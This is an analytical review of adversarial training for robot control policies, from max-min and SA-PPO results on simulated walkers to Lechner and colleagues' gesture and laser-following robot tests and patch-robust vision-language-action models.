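Training may not reach a policy that is both robust and optimal, even when one exists. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that have the same best policy under the restricted adversary. Standard training follows the gradient of the nominal value, while max-min training follows the gradient of the value under the strongest adversary, recomputing that adversary as the policy changes.

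Both methods stop at stationary policies, where the gradient is zero and no small change helps. For max-min training, Li and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ steps, down to a floor that depends on how accurately the inner search finds the adversary. They assume that the adversary's objective for every sampled action is strongly convex, so it curves upwards like a bowl as the reading changes. This assumption fails even for a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a linear function of its reading, if the sampled return is positive, because the objective then curves downwards. Even where the theorem holds, it does not establish how good the stationary policy is.

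Li and colleagues give a geometric explanation for poor stationary policies. A policy's worst-case value is never above its nominal value, and the gap is small for robust policies and large for fragile ones. The adversary can therefore open a valley in the objective between two groups of robust policies, and gradient training cannot cross it. In their example, a problem with two states and two actions, removing a single policy splits the set of robust policies in two, and training from about a third of the starting policies ends at a robust policy of low value. They prove that in such a problem, adversarial training can achieve less than half of standard training's margin over the worst possible policy.

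The valley is easy to compute in an invented problem of the same size. A robot is either at its base or at a work site, and it can rest or work in either place. Resting at the base earns 0.5, while working there earns nothing and moves the robot to the site. At the site, working earns 1 per step, and resting earns nothing and sends the robot back to the base. Working is the better long-run choice in both places, so an adversary that swaps the two location readings never changes the best action, and the consistency assumption holds.

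Suppose the policy works with the same probability $p$ at either reading. The adversary is then powerless, and the robot is at the site a share $p$ of the time. Its average earnings per step are

$$\tfrac12(1-p)^2+p^2$$

This is 0.5 at $p=0$, falls to 0.33 at $p=1/3$, and rises to 1 at $p=1$. Max-min training that starts with $p$ below one third lowers it to zero, where the robot always rests. Working more often only at the site would not help, because the adversary would show the robot the base reading there.

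Without the adversary, the two readings are reliable, so the policy can first learn to work at the site. Once it has, going there also raises its return. Standard training then reaches the best policy, provided some runs start at the site. The trapped policy gets half that policy's return and chooses wrongly in both places. A policy that is both robust and optimal exists, so this systematic error comes from the path that training took.

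### Tests on simulated robots

Li and colleagues compared the two methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on four walking robots. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner and Ant has four legs. The robots earn reward mainly for moving forward. The adversary could shift every normalised reading by up to 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two. Both methods used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that makes successful actions more likely but limits how much each update changes the policy.

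For each method and robot, the reported results come from the policy with median performance among 17 trained, averaged over 50 runs. Each policy was tested against six attacks, from random noise to adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. The worst-case columns give the lowest of the six average returns.

| Robot | Nominal, standard | Nominal, max-min | Worst case, standard | Worst case, max-min |
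|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2101 | 79 | 1001 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 2095 | 336 | 1270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 1412 | −213 | 1079 |
| Ant | 5381 | 1709 | −3107 | 1648 |

Small false readings ruin policies produced by standard training. Max-min training gives some protection but lowers the nominal return by between 32% and 72%. The experiment therefore suggests that max-min training is biased towards low-return policies, but it does not show in which states the robots act badly, since a low return could come from a slow gait throughout or from occasional falls.

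A mismatch between training and testing, rather than valleys, could explain part of the loss in nominal return. The max-min policies trained on perturbed readings, so accurate readings may be unfamiliar to them. This would fit the result that an attack guided by the learned value function *raised* the max-min policy's return on three of the four robots, from 2101 to 3156 on Hopper.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, BARPO, that helps to separate the two explanations. It trains the policy against an adversary that picks whichever reading most changes the policy's action distribution. Such a change need not lower the return, so this adversary is usually weaker than the strongest one and should leave shallower valleys. The training is bilevel because the adversary and the policy optimise different objectives.

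With this change alone, the nominal return rose above that of max-min training by about 75% on Hopper, 104% on Walker2d, 156% on HalfCheetah and 113% on Ant. The worst-case return rose by 4%, 173%, 209% and 61%, in the same order. The policy still trained on perturbed readings, so the mismatch between those and accurate readings cannot explain the whole loss in nominal return, and the choice of adversary must account for much of it. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the nominal return was still around 30% below that of standard training.

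The full version of BARPO adds the standard objective, which closes most of the remaining gap. Adding the standard objective to max-min training also works. That combination's nominal returns are up to about 7% higher than BARPO's on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, but lower on Walker2d (4206 against 4732). BARPO's worst-case returns are higher on all four, by 19% on Hopper, 8% on Walker2d, 193% on HalfCheetah and 138% on Ant. Lechner and colleagues' objective for robots also combines an ordinary loss with a worst-case loss, so the collapse in nominal return under pure max-min training is a poor basis for predicting how their method will perform.

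### Penalising sensitivity instead

Zhang and colleagues avoid the max-min problem over returns altogether. Their method, SA-PPO, follows from the bound on the adversary's damage. The policy outputs a mean command $\mu(s)$ and adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. To the usual PPO loss they add, for each visited state,

$$\kappa\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\tfrac12\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

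The penalty is a weight $\kappa$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action distribution at the true reading and its distribution at the false reading that changes it most. The same change in the command adds more to the penalty when the policy's own noise is small. Computing the penalty still requires searching for the worst false reading, but the policy acts on accurate readings during training, so no adversary lowers its returns.

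The penalty and its gradient are both zero at $\hat s = s$, so plain gradient ascent from the true reading never moves. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or compute an upper bound on the maximum, much as certified training does.

Two other methods in the comparison by Li and colleagues also modify the standard objective. RADIAL-PPO adds a loss computed from interval bounds on the network's output. WocaR-PPO estimates the policy's worst-case value and adds a smoothness penalty. The table lists nominal return first and worst-case return second.

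| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3254 / 993 | 2531 / 426 | 4739 / 1327 | 4358 / 2364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3629 / 1171 | 4226 / 1064 | 4723 / 2270 | 4069 / 1830 |
| BARPO | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

SA-PPO's nominal return is 14% above standard PPO's on Hopper, 5% above it on Walker2d, about the same on Ant, and 5% below it on HalfCheetah. Training against false readings therefore does not always lower returns much. The other two methods are less consistent, since RADIAL-PPO's return is 46% below standard PPO's on Walker2d and WocaR-PPO's is 24% below it on Ant.

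SA-PPO also has a higher worst-case return than max-min training on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, and BARPO does on all four robots. Max-min training is designed to maximise this return. If the six attacks come close to the true worst case, max-min training fell well short of the best achievable worst-case return, which fits the account of stationary policies better than an unavoidable tradeoff does. The comparison is not quite even, because Li and colleagues tuned a weight for each penalty method, and pure max-min training has no such weight.

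The 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 state variables, SA-PPO with the noisy search had a return of 6624 without an attack and 6074 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 5271 and 884 for standard PPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps in tasks with many state variables even without an adversary. The penalty had mixed effects on DDPG, an algorithm whose policy gives a single command for each state. With the noisy search, it raised the return without an attack from 1870 to 3318 on Walker2d and from 1487 to 2186 on Ant, but lowered it slightly on Hopper, from 3302 to 3068. They also applied related penalties to policies for Atari games.

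Zhang and colleagues also tried attacking the readings during ordinary PPO training. With every step under attack, the nominal return fell from 3168 to 6 on Hopper and from 4620 to −113 on Walker2d. The choice of attack may have made this worse. PPO learns the value of states but not of actions, so the attack searched for the false reading that would have the lowest value if it were the true state. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is the wrong target, because the damage depends on what the policy's response to the false reading does in the true state. The policy therefore trains on readings that are misleading but not necessarily harmful. The max-min policy of 2025 had a return of 2101 on the same robot with the same budget, so the loss depends heavily on the attack, even among methods that attack every step.

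Worst-case returns also depend on which attacks are tested. In 2020, the strongest of five attacks reduced SA-PPO's return on Walker2d to 2468. Five years later, Li and colleagues trained new policies with the same method and budget and added attacks that learn from experience. One of these reduced the return to 997. SA-PPO was less robust than it first appeared, and new attacks could lower BARPO's worst-case returns too.

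### Why a relative drop flatters weak policies

Li and colleagues define robustness as the change in return under attack divided by the nominal return:

$$\frac{V_{\text{attack}}-V_{\text{nominal}}}{V_{\text{nominal}}}$$

By this measure, max-min training gives the most robust policy on all four robots. On Ant, its return drops by less than 4% under the worst attack, compared with 44% for BARPO and 56% for SA-PPO. But SA-PPO still earns 2355 under its worst attack, more than the max-min policy earns with accurate readings.

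A policy can score well on this measure by earning little even without an attack. A robot that ignored its sensors and earned a steady 10 points would have a drop of zero, the best possible score for a policy that no attack improves. Training can easily produce such a policy by accident, because ignoring the readings is the surest way to be unaffected by false ones. Ignoring them was the right response in the three-state example, where the adversary could disguise any state. It would be a mistake for the walking robots, since policies trained with SA-PPO and BARPO use their readings and earn more both with and without an attack.

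## Tests on a physical robot that follows a person

Lechner and colleagues tested their 2021 claim on a physical robot, whereas the walking robots existed only in a simulator. The physical robot has four wheels, a camera and a laser rangefinder. A gesture network classifies the camera images and switches the robot on or off when the person gives the matching signal. While the robot is on, a follow network turns each laser scan into one of the seven drive commands. No hand-written rules correct the output of either network.

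The gesture network received adversarial training against small pixel changes, and the follow network received certified training on safety domains. Because each method was tried on only one task, any difference between the two networks' errors could come from the task, the method, or both.

### The gesture network

The gesture network is a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Lechner and colleagues trained it further on 1,825 images in three classes: enable, disable and idle (no signal). They used the fast gradient sign method with budgets of 0, 1 and 2 levels on the 256-level brightness scale of each colour channel. A budget of 0 is standard training, and people cannot see a change of 2 levels.

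They then tested each network in seven scenarios, which Lechner describes in his thesis. In the first, the operator switches the robot on, leads it forward and switches it off, then switches it on again, makes it back up and switches it off. The second repeats this with the operator wearing a surgical mask, and the third takes place in direct sunlight. In the fourth, the operator moves around without giving any signal, and the robot should stay idle. The fifth starts with the robot under a desk that blocks part of its view. The last two repeat the first and the fourth under artificial light, though the thesis lists them in one order in its text and the opposite order in its table.

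The counts below include only misreadings that switched the robot on or off. A false "enable" while the robot is already on has no effect, so it is not counted.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Surgical mask | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Direct sunlight | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Staying idle | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Out of the garage (desk) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial light, idle | 0 | 0 | 3 |
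| Artificial light, following | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total misreadings** | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Accuracy on validation images, no attack | 98.4% | 92.8% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy on training images, under attack | 99.7% | 52.0% | 32.5% |

A budget of 1 raised the error rate on validation images from 1.6% to 7.2% but did not increase the number of misreadings on the robot. With a budget of 2, the error rate was 28.1% and the robot switched wrongly 18 times. In TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*, Lechner said the network "sporadically turned the robot on and off" without a clear command.

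### Are the gesture errors transient?

Lechner and colleagues observed that the errors were spread uniformly over the scenarios and concluded that adversarial training causes transient errors, as their theory predicts. But 18 errors are too few to show that the spread is even. The counts at ε = 2 range from 1 to 5 per scenario, with an average of 2.6. A chi-squared test does not reject an even spread (p is about 0.4), but if four of the scenarios tended to cause three times as many errors as the other three, the test would still fail to detect this about three times out of four. The counts also depend on how long each scenario lasted, which the paper does not report.

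Errors are transient only if each one is isolated among similar inputs, so an even spread over scenarios would not make them transient. A network that is somewhat worse on every kind of image would also have evenly spread errors, but those would be closer to systematic errors.

The error count does not distinguish a single wrong frame from a long run of them. If the network wrongly classifies one camera frame as "enable", the robot switches on, which counts as one error. A hundred such frames in a row also count as one error, because only the first changes anything. The length of each run would help to show which kind of error occurred. Single wrong frames would suggest transient errors, while long runs would suggest that the network misclassifies a whole region of images, since successive frames are usually similar. In his thesis, Lechner says only that the sporadic errors suggest a tendency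 towards transient ones.

### The follow network

The follow network learned from 2,705 scans, with another 570 for validation, both spread evenly over the seven commands. Safety level 0 is standard training. At the other levels, the network must never choose a forward command when an object is within 20 centimetres of the robot's front, which covers about 240 beams in the middle of the scan. The levels differ in which scans the rule covers:

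- **Level 1:** three neighbouring beams read at most 20 centimetres, and all other beams read at most 3 metres.
- **Level 2:** one such short reading is enough, and all other beams read at most 3 metres.
- **Level 3:** one short reading is enough, and all other beams read at most 4 metres.

At level 2, the other 540 readings can take any value up to 3 metres, including combinations that no real room could produce. Each level includes every scan covered by the level below it.

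The robot passed a scenario only if it manoeuvred correctly from start to finish.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Around boxes | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Out of a corner | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Through a gate | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Around a table | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Garage parking | pass | pass | pass | fail |
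| Narrow hallway | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| **Passed** | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Training accuracy | 98.8% | 99.7% | 97.1% | 57.3% |
| Validation accuracy | 84.7% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 53.2% |

The scenarios alone clearly show only the collapse at level 3. Levels 0 and 1 had two failures in 14 runs, both at level 1, but that would happen 23% of the time if the two failures fell at random among the runs. The validation scans are better evidence that the level 1 network was worse, since it got about 132 of the 570 wrong and the standard network got about 87 wrong.

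But the safety domains may not have caused all of that drop. According to his thesis, Lechner trained the standard network for 20 passes over the data and the others for 2,000. The level 1 network fits its training scans slightly better than the standard one but does worse on new scans, the usual sign of overfitting. A standard network trained for 2,000 passes would show how much of the drop comes from the longer training, but neither the paper nor the thesis includes one.

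The high training accuracy at level 1 also makes it doubtful that the theorem about errors outside the domains applies. Even the repaired proof requires the average training loss to be at least as high as the worst loss inside the domains, and at 99.7% training accuracy the average was probably very low.

### An object ten centimetres ahead

The certified networks gained the protection their training was meant to provide. Lechner and colleagues found a manipulated scan that showed a large object 10 centimetres in front of the robot, yet the standard network chose "forward". The networks at levels 1 to 3 cannot make this mistake on any scan that their safety domains cover. The standard network, which drove best, was therefore the only one that false readings could cause to drive into such an object.

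The guarantee does not rule out every collision. At levels 1 and 2, it does not apply if any other beam reads more than 3 metres, which could easily happen in a large room, unless the software caps long readings. It also does not apply to an object 21 centimetres away, even if the robot needs more distance than that to stop. Lechner told TechTalks that the standard network had never crashed the robot, so he questioned the point of adversarial training. But nobody tampered with the rangefinder during the seven scenarios, so those runs could not reveal the danger that the attack exposed.

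### Would nested failures show a conditional error?

Lechner and colleagues classify the follow network's errors as conditional, partly because the level 2 and level 3 networks failed every scenario that the level 1 network failed.

The level 3 network failed all seven scenarios, so its failures include those of the other networks. The only informative overlap is that the three failures at level 2 include both failures at level 1. Three scenarios drawn at random from the seven would include both level 1 failures one time in seven.

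We should also expect nested failures if each network is simply worse than the one before and some scenarios are harder than others. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, found nearly the same pattern in 66 image classifiers. For each pair, they measured the share of images that the less accurate classifier got right and the more accurate one got wrong. This share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them. If two classifiers with accuracies of 60% and 80% erred independently, it would be 12%. Weaker classifiers mostly fail where stronger ones do, and on other images too, so nested failures do not show that safety domains moved any errors.

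### Failures during forward motion

Lechner and colleagues also base their argument on the fact that the level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, which they describe as close to the border of the safety domains. A robot that follows someone probably spends most of its time driving forward, so most failures would occur then in any case. The paper does not report how much of each route the robot drove in reverse.

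Forward motion is also not obviously close to the border. When the robot drives towards a person 1.5 metres away with nothing else nearby, the shortest reading in front would have to fall by 1.3 metres to enter a domain. When it backs away from a person at 0.6 metres, that reading would have to fall by only 0.4 metres. If distance to the border determined where the errors occur, backing up should be affected at least as much.

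A bias against forward commands would explain the failures better. The safety domains penalise forward commands but not backward ones, so a network that generalises too broadly from them will stop or reverse when it should advance. In the stop/go example, adversarial training likewise reduced errors on one command and increased them on the other. TechTalks reports that the follow network became too defensive and avoided harmless places such as narrow hallways.

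The two networks failed in scenarios that fit this explanation. Boxes, a gate and a narrow hallway all bring obstacles close to the robot while the way ahead is clear. These failures are the experiment's best evidence that the training moved errors to particular situations, but they are not conclusive. Tight spaces may be hard for any controller, and a weaker standard network might have failed in the same three scenarios.

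### Two networks that did not learn their task

At ε = 2, the gesture network classified only 32.5% of its training images correctly under attack, about what random guessing among three classes would achieve. Lechner and colleagues later reported that 905 of the 2,029 images show no signal, so a network that always answered "idle" would have done better, with 44.6% correct with or without an attack. The training therefore failed at its objective, and the robot's behaviour at ε = 2 is poor evidence of what a successfully trained robust network would do.

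The likely cause is that too little of the network could change during training. According to the 2021 paper, Lechner and colleagues trained only the last few layers, to avoid overfitting, but the thesis describes two passes of training on all layers at a very low learning rate. Suppose the fixed layers compute a number that is 1 for "enable" and −1 for "disable", and an attack can shift it by 2. The attack can then make either gesture look exactly like the other, so no later layer can tell them apart.

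Lechner later trained all layers of a ResNet50 from the start, again with a budget of 2. It classified 98.7% of the validation images correctly, and 96.0% under an attack of the same size, so the budget itself does not explain why the 2021 network did so badly on its own data. On photographs from another time and place, the ResNet50 did worse than a network trained the standard way.

The level 3 follow network also failed to fit its training data, and its accuracy suggests that it never chose a forward command. Four of the seven commands do not move the robot forward, so a network that never chose a forward command and made no other mistakes would score 4/7, or 57.1%. The level 3 network's training accuracy was 57.3%. A robot that never moved forward could not follow anyone, which would explain why it failed all seven scenarios. If this is what happened, the network does have a conditional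 error, and we can name the region in advance as the scans that call for a forward command. Accuracy for each command would confirm this, but Lechner and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

The level 3 rule does not require the robot to stand still. A network could score the commands in the ordinary way and subtract a penalty from every forward command whenever any front beam reads less than 25 centimetres. If the penalty were large enough, interval bound propagation could verify such a network for readings up to 4 metres as well as up to 3. The collapse at level 3 is therefore more likely a failure of the training procedure than a conflict between safety and following.

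### A comparison that could decide

A fair test would compare the level 1 network with a standard network that has the same average error, meaning that it also gets about 132 of the 570 validation scans wrong. This would show whether certified training shifts errors or only reduces skill overall. About 244 of the scans call for a forward command. If both networks make the same share of their errors on those scans, certified training has only reduced skill. If the level 1 network makes clearly more errors there and fewer on the rest, the training has shifted errors. The test would not require the robot, but it would need several networks of each kind, because retraining alone also changes which scans a network gets wrong.

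A finer comparison would go scan by scan. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency for this purpose, a measure of whether two classifiers err on the same inputs more often than their accuracies predict:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of scans on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if they erred independently. Two networks that are each right 77% of the time would agree on 64.6% of scans by chance. If they agree on 82%, $\kappa$ is 0.49. If certified training moves errors to different scans, $\kappa$ should be lower between a certified network and an equally accurate standard one than between two standard networks.

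This comparison needs networks of equal accuracy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that a difference in accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can be, and that $\kappa$ is zero whenever exactly one of the two classifiers makes no errors. The standard follow network passed all seven scenarios, so its $\kappa$ with either the level 1 or the level 2 network is zero wherever those networks failed. Between levels 1 and 2, $\kappa$ is 0.70, the highest value that their pass rates allow, but seven scenarios are far too few to draw any conclusion from it. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval for $\kappa$ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

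Changing the safety domains would test the cause more directly. One could train more networks on scans that cover the area behind the robot, with the requirement that they never reverse when an object is close behind it. If safety domains determine where errors occur, these networks should fail while backing up but drive forward as well as before. If they also failed at the boxes, the gate and the hallway, the difficulty of those places would be the better explanation.

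## Simulated driving and larger models

The networks that failed on the robot in 2021 were small or poorly trained, so better methods might have avoided the failures. In a follow-up study, Lechner and colleagues trained 456 models to test five remedies that other researchers had proposed. They reused the gesture images and laser scans and added a simulated car. The study was released in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023.

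### Five remedies

The simplest remedy is a larger network, since in theory a network needs far more parameters to fit data smoothly than just to fit it. Another is to replace the usual convolutional network, whose early layers combine only neighbouring pixels, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. In earlier comparisons, transformers were harder to attack than convolutional networks.

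The other three remedies are smaller changes. Most networks use the activation function $\max(0,x)$, whose slope jumps at zero, and SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, is a smooth alternative. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training, and adversarial training seems to need more of it than standard training. In adversarial weight perturbation, the adversary shifts the network's weights as well as its inputs. Training then favours networks that still work when their weights shift slightly, and these tend to do better on new data.

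### Crashes in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

The driving network predicts the curvature of the road ahead from a camera image. It learns from recordings of a human driver on a test track in summer and winter. Lechner and colleagues trained each design with every budget from 0 (standard training) to 8. They tested each combination in 400 simulator runs, 100 each in summer, in winter, in autumn and at night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

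In summer and winter, most of the standard networks completed all 200 runs. Crashes increased with the training budget, and at the larger budgets no network drove safely. The enlarged convolutional network (7.7 million parameters, compared with 440,000 for the baseline) and the transformer (2.0 million) performed best at large budgets. Extra weight decay helped only at small budgets, and the smooth activation made the driving worse.

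A small invented example suggests why a controller might tolerate a small budget and then fail at a larger one. Half of a road is straight, and the other half bends left or right with a curvature of 1. The controller reads a cue $x$ that equals the curvature and steers by $wx$, so $w=1$ is exactly right. If an adversary can shift the cue by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst-case error for $w$ between 0 and 1 is $(1-w)|x| + w\varepsilon$. The average square of this error is smallest at $w=1$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.5. For budgets between 0.5 and 1, the best value is

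$$w = \frac{0.5-0.5\,\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.6$ the controller steers only 77% as sharply as it should, and at 0.8 only 29%. When the cue is accurate, it drives the straights perfectly and errs only in the bends, where its corrections are too weak and the car would run wide. The linear control results suggested this kind of conditional error for false readings. If the simulated cars failed in the same way, their crashes should cluster at bends, but Lechner and colleagues count the crashes without saying where on the road they happened.

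They do separate the crashes by season and time of day. Adversarial training hurt every design in the unfamiliar conditions, most of all in autumn, and no adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night driving. Standard training gave the best results across all four conditions. Adversarial training thus added errors in a region fixed in advance, the conditions missing from the training data. This fits the staircase example by Raghunathan and colleagues, where the added errors also lay away from the training samples.

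But lower skill could produce the same pattern. A standard network that crashed as often in summer as an adversarially trained one might also do much worse in autumn. Such a network would be easy to add as a control, for instance by stopping standard training early. No adversary altered the images while the car was driving, so the runs measure how much adversarial training worsens nominal performance, but not how much protection it provides.

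### Gestures: the same network with and without an adversary

For the gesture task, Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of six pretrained image classifiers, with five training runs per setting. They measured nominal accuracy on 459 new images, taken separately to resemble real use. They measured robust accuracy on held-out images from the original collection, under an attack with a budget of 8. The table gives nominal accuracy first and robust accuracy second, in percent.

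| Network (parameters) | Standard | ε = 2 | ε = 8 with weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million) | 93.5 / 2.3 | 76.0 / 55.3 | 41.4 / 47.6 |
| ResNet101 (43 million) | 85.9 / 3.8 | 76.1 / 54.8 | 41.7 / 44.2 |
| ResNet152 (58 million) | 87.2 / 4.4 | 75.8 / 66.7 | 41.7 / 44.2 |
| ViT-Small (22 million) | 94.1 / 0.8 | 83.3 / 48.0 | 66.6 / 61.4 |
| ViT-Base (86 million) | 82.3 / 11.7 | 84.5 / 61.4 | 80.0 / 76.0 |
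| ViT-Large (304 million) | 85.9 / 20.8 | 89.6 / 67.1 | 88.9 / 89.7 |

In the largest transformer, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 20.8% to 89.7% and test accuracy by three points. The five runs varied enough that the rise in test accuracy could be chance, but a large drop in test accuracy is unlikely. The rise may also come from weight perturbation rather than the adversarial images. Weight perturbation can improve accuracy on new data by itself, and Lechner and colleagues did not combine it with standard training.

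The low scores at the top right probably come from networks that stopped using the image and always answered "idle". That answer is right for 190 of the 459 test images, or 41.4%, and for 44.6% of the original collection. Of the 24 settings with a budget of 4 or more, eight ended with a test accuracy between 41% and 42%. If these eight networks always answer "idle", they make no errors on "idle" images and get every "enable" and "disable" image wrong, so the robot would never switch on. That is an extreme conditional error, but it comes from failed training, since ViT-Large learned the task with the same budget.

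Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of nominal accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude". For gestures, they compare the adversarially trained networks with the best standard ones, of which ViT-Small is the most accurate at 94.1%. That is the right comparison for someone choosing a network for a robot, but it mixes the effects of adversarial training and of changing the network. Even so, replacing the standard ViT-Small with the adversarially trained ViT-Large lowers test accuracy by 5.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 88.9 points. If we take these figures at face value, the standard network is the better choice only if an adversary alters fewer than about 5.5% of the images. The conclusion therefore depends on how likely an attack is, and many robots may never face one.

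The figures are not fully comparable, however. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network also classifies it correctly without an attack, so robust accuracy cannot exceed nominal accuracy on the same images. ViT-Large's robust accuracy is higher than its test accuracy only because the new test images are harder. The attack is also fairly weak. It takes several fast-gradient steps from the original image and has no random restarts, so a stronger attack might find many more errors. But even if ViT-Large's true robust accuracy were only 50%, the break-even point would be below 10% of images.

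### Sixteen times as many parameters for the laser network

The laser-following task is a cleaner test of model size because Lechner and colleagues widened one design in steps without changing its structure. The table shows validation accuracy. Level 0 is standard training, and levels 2 and 3 are the stricter safety domains from the robot tests.

| Parameters | Level 0 | Level 2 | Gap to level 0 | Level 3 |
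|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360,000 | 83.2% | 76.3% | 6.9 | 51.8% |
| 1.4 million | 84.7% | 76.8% | 7.9 | 52.8% |
| 3.2 million | 83.9% | 76.1% | 7.8 | 53.3% |
| 5.7 million | 85.2% | 78.5% | 6.7 | 53.9% |

The widest network reached 78.7% at level 1 with certified training and 85.2% with standard training. Both gained a little from the extra width, so the gap stayed at about seven points. The two widest networks have well over the 1.46 million parameters that the theory requires for this dataset. If too few parameters had caused the loss, the gap should have narrowed at these widths, although variation between runs could hide a change of two or three points. Part of the gap may again come from overfitting, because the certified networks trained for far longer than the standard ones.

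Networks with smooth activations did much worse. Interval bound propagation needs a function that never decreases, but SiLU falls from −0.24 at −2 to about −0.28 before rising to 0 at 0. Lechner and colleagues therefore used another smooth function, ELU, and every certified network with it scored between 52% and 54%, even at level 1. These networks may have lost the forward commands altogether, as the level 3 network on the robot apparently did.

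Size is therefore at most one condition among several. Larger transformers lost less accuracy on gestures, and the larger convolutional network crashed less at high budgets. But at ε = 2 all three ResNets scored about 76% on the test images, while ViT-Small, the smallest of the six networks, scored 83.3%. The results also don't show whether size changes the *kind* of error. Lechner and colleagues report overall accuracy and crash counts, which don't show whether a network's mistakes are scattered or concentrated on a single command. Accuracy for each gesture and drive command would help answer this.

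### Robot policies that follow written instructions

Since 2025, researchers have applied adversarial training to much larger controllers, including vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output the movements of a robot arm. Most tests use LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

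The adversary here usually adds a patch, a printed picture somewhere in the camera's view. It may contain any pattern but covers only about 5% of the image. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) search for a patch that pushes the output of the model's visual encoder as far as possible from its normal value. The encoder is the part that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model. They then retrain only this part. If $E_0$ is the original encoder, $v$ an image and $\tilde v$ the same image with a patch, the new encoder $E$ minimises the average of

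$$\tfrac12\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2+\tfrac12\|E(\tilde v)-E_0(v)\|^2$$

The first term preserves the encoder's behaviour on clean images, and the second makes it treat a patched image like a clean one. Training changes the patch at every step and restarts the search from a random patch every 1,000 steps.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this method on three models. The table gives their success rates, in percent, on two suites before and after the retraining. OpenVLA uses one camera, while the other two models use a second one on the robot's wrist.

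| Model and suite | No patch, before | No patch, after | Patch, before | Patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2 | 77.2 | 0.0 | 60.4 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2 | 96.4 | 22.2 | 96.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2 | 92.6 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| π0, Goal | 93.8 | 92.2 | 49.6 | 89.4 |
| π0, Long | 81.0 | 78.6 | 32.8 | 72.6 |

Nominal success fell in all six cases, but by less than three points, far less than in the driving and gesture experiments. The size of the models may not be the reason. A patch leaves 95% of the image intact, so it can rarely make two different scenes look the same, whereas an attack that can change every pixel by up to 8 alters the whole picture. The retraining also includes a term that keeps the encoder close to its original behaviour. In a later variant of the method, removing a similar term raised the failure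 rate without a patch from 14.4% to 31.6% on the Spatial suite.

The robust success rates depend on the attack. The table's results are for the patches that were strongest against the original models. When Zhang and colleagues searched for new patches against the retrained OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate fell to 85.4% on Goal and 43.8% on Long. Xu and colleagues had reported only 26.1% and 8.8% for the retrained OpenVLA on these suites, less than half the rates in the table. A different choice of patches may explain the difference.

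### Which failures remain

In Xu and colleagues' results, the retrained OpenVLA kept roughly 74% of its patch-free success rate on the Spatial suite when a patch was present, 50% on Object, 34% on Goal and 17% on Long. Long tasks give the patch more chances to cause a mistake, and one mistake can ruin the rest of the task. The remaining failures are therefore concentrated in long tasks, but so were the original model's failures without a patch.

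After retraining, failures without a patch rose by about four percentage points on Spatial and five on Object but fell by four on Goal, which seems to show errors moving between suites. The fall on Goal is doubtful, because Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, measured a failure rate of 20.8% for the original model on that suite, whereas the earlier paper reported 26.9%. Compared with the lower figure, the retrained model did slightly worse on Goal too, and so on every suite.

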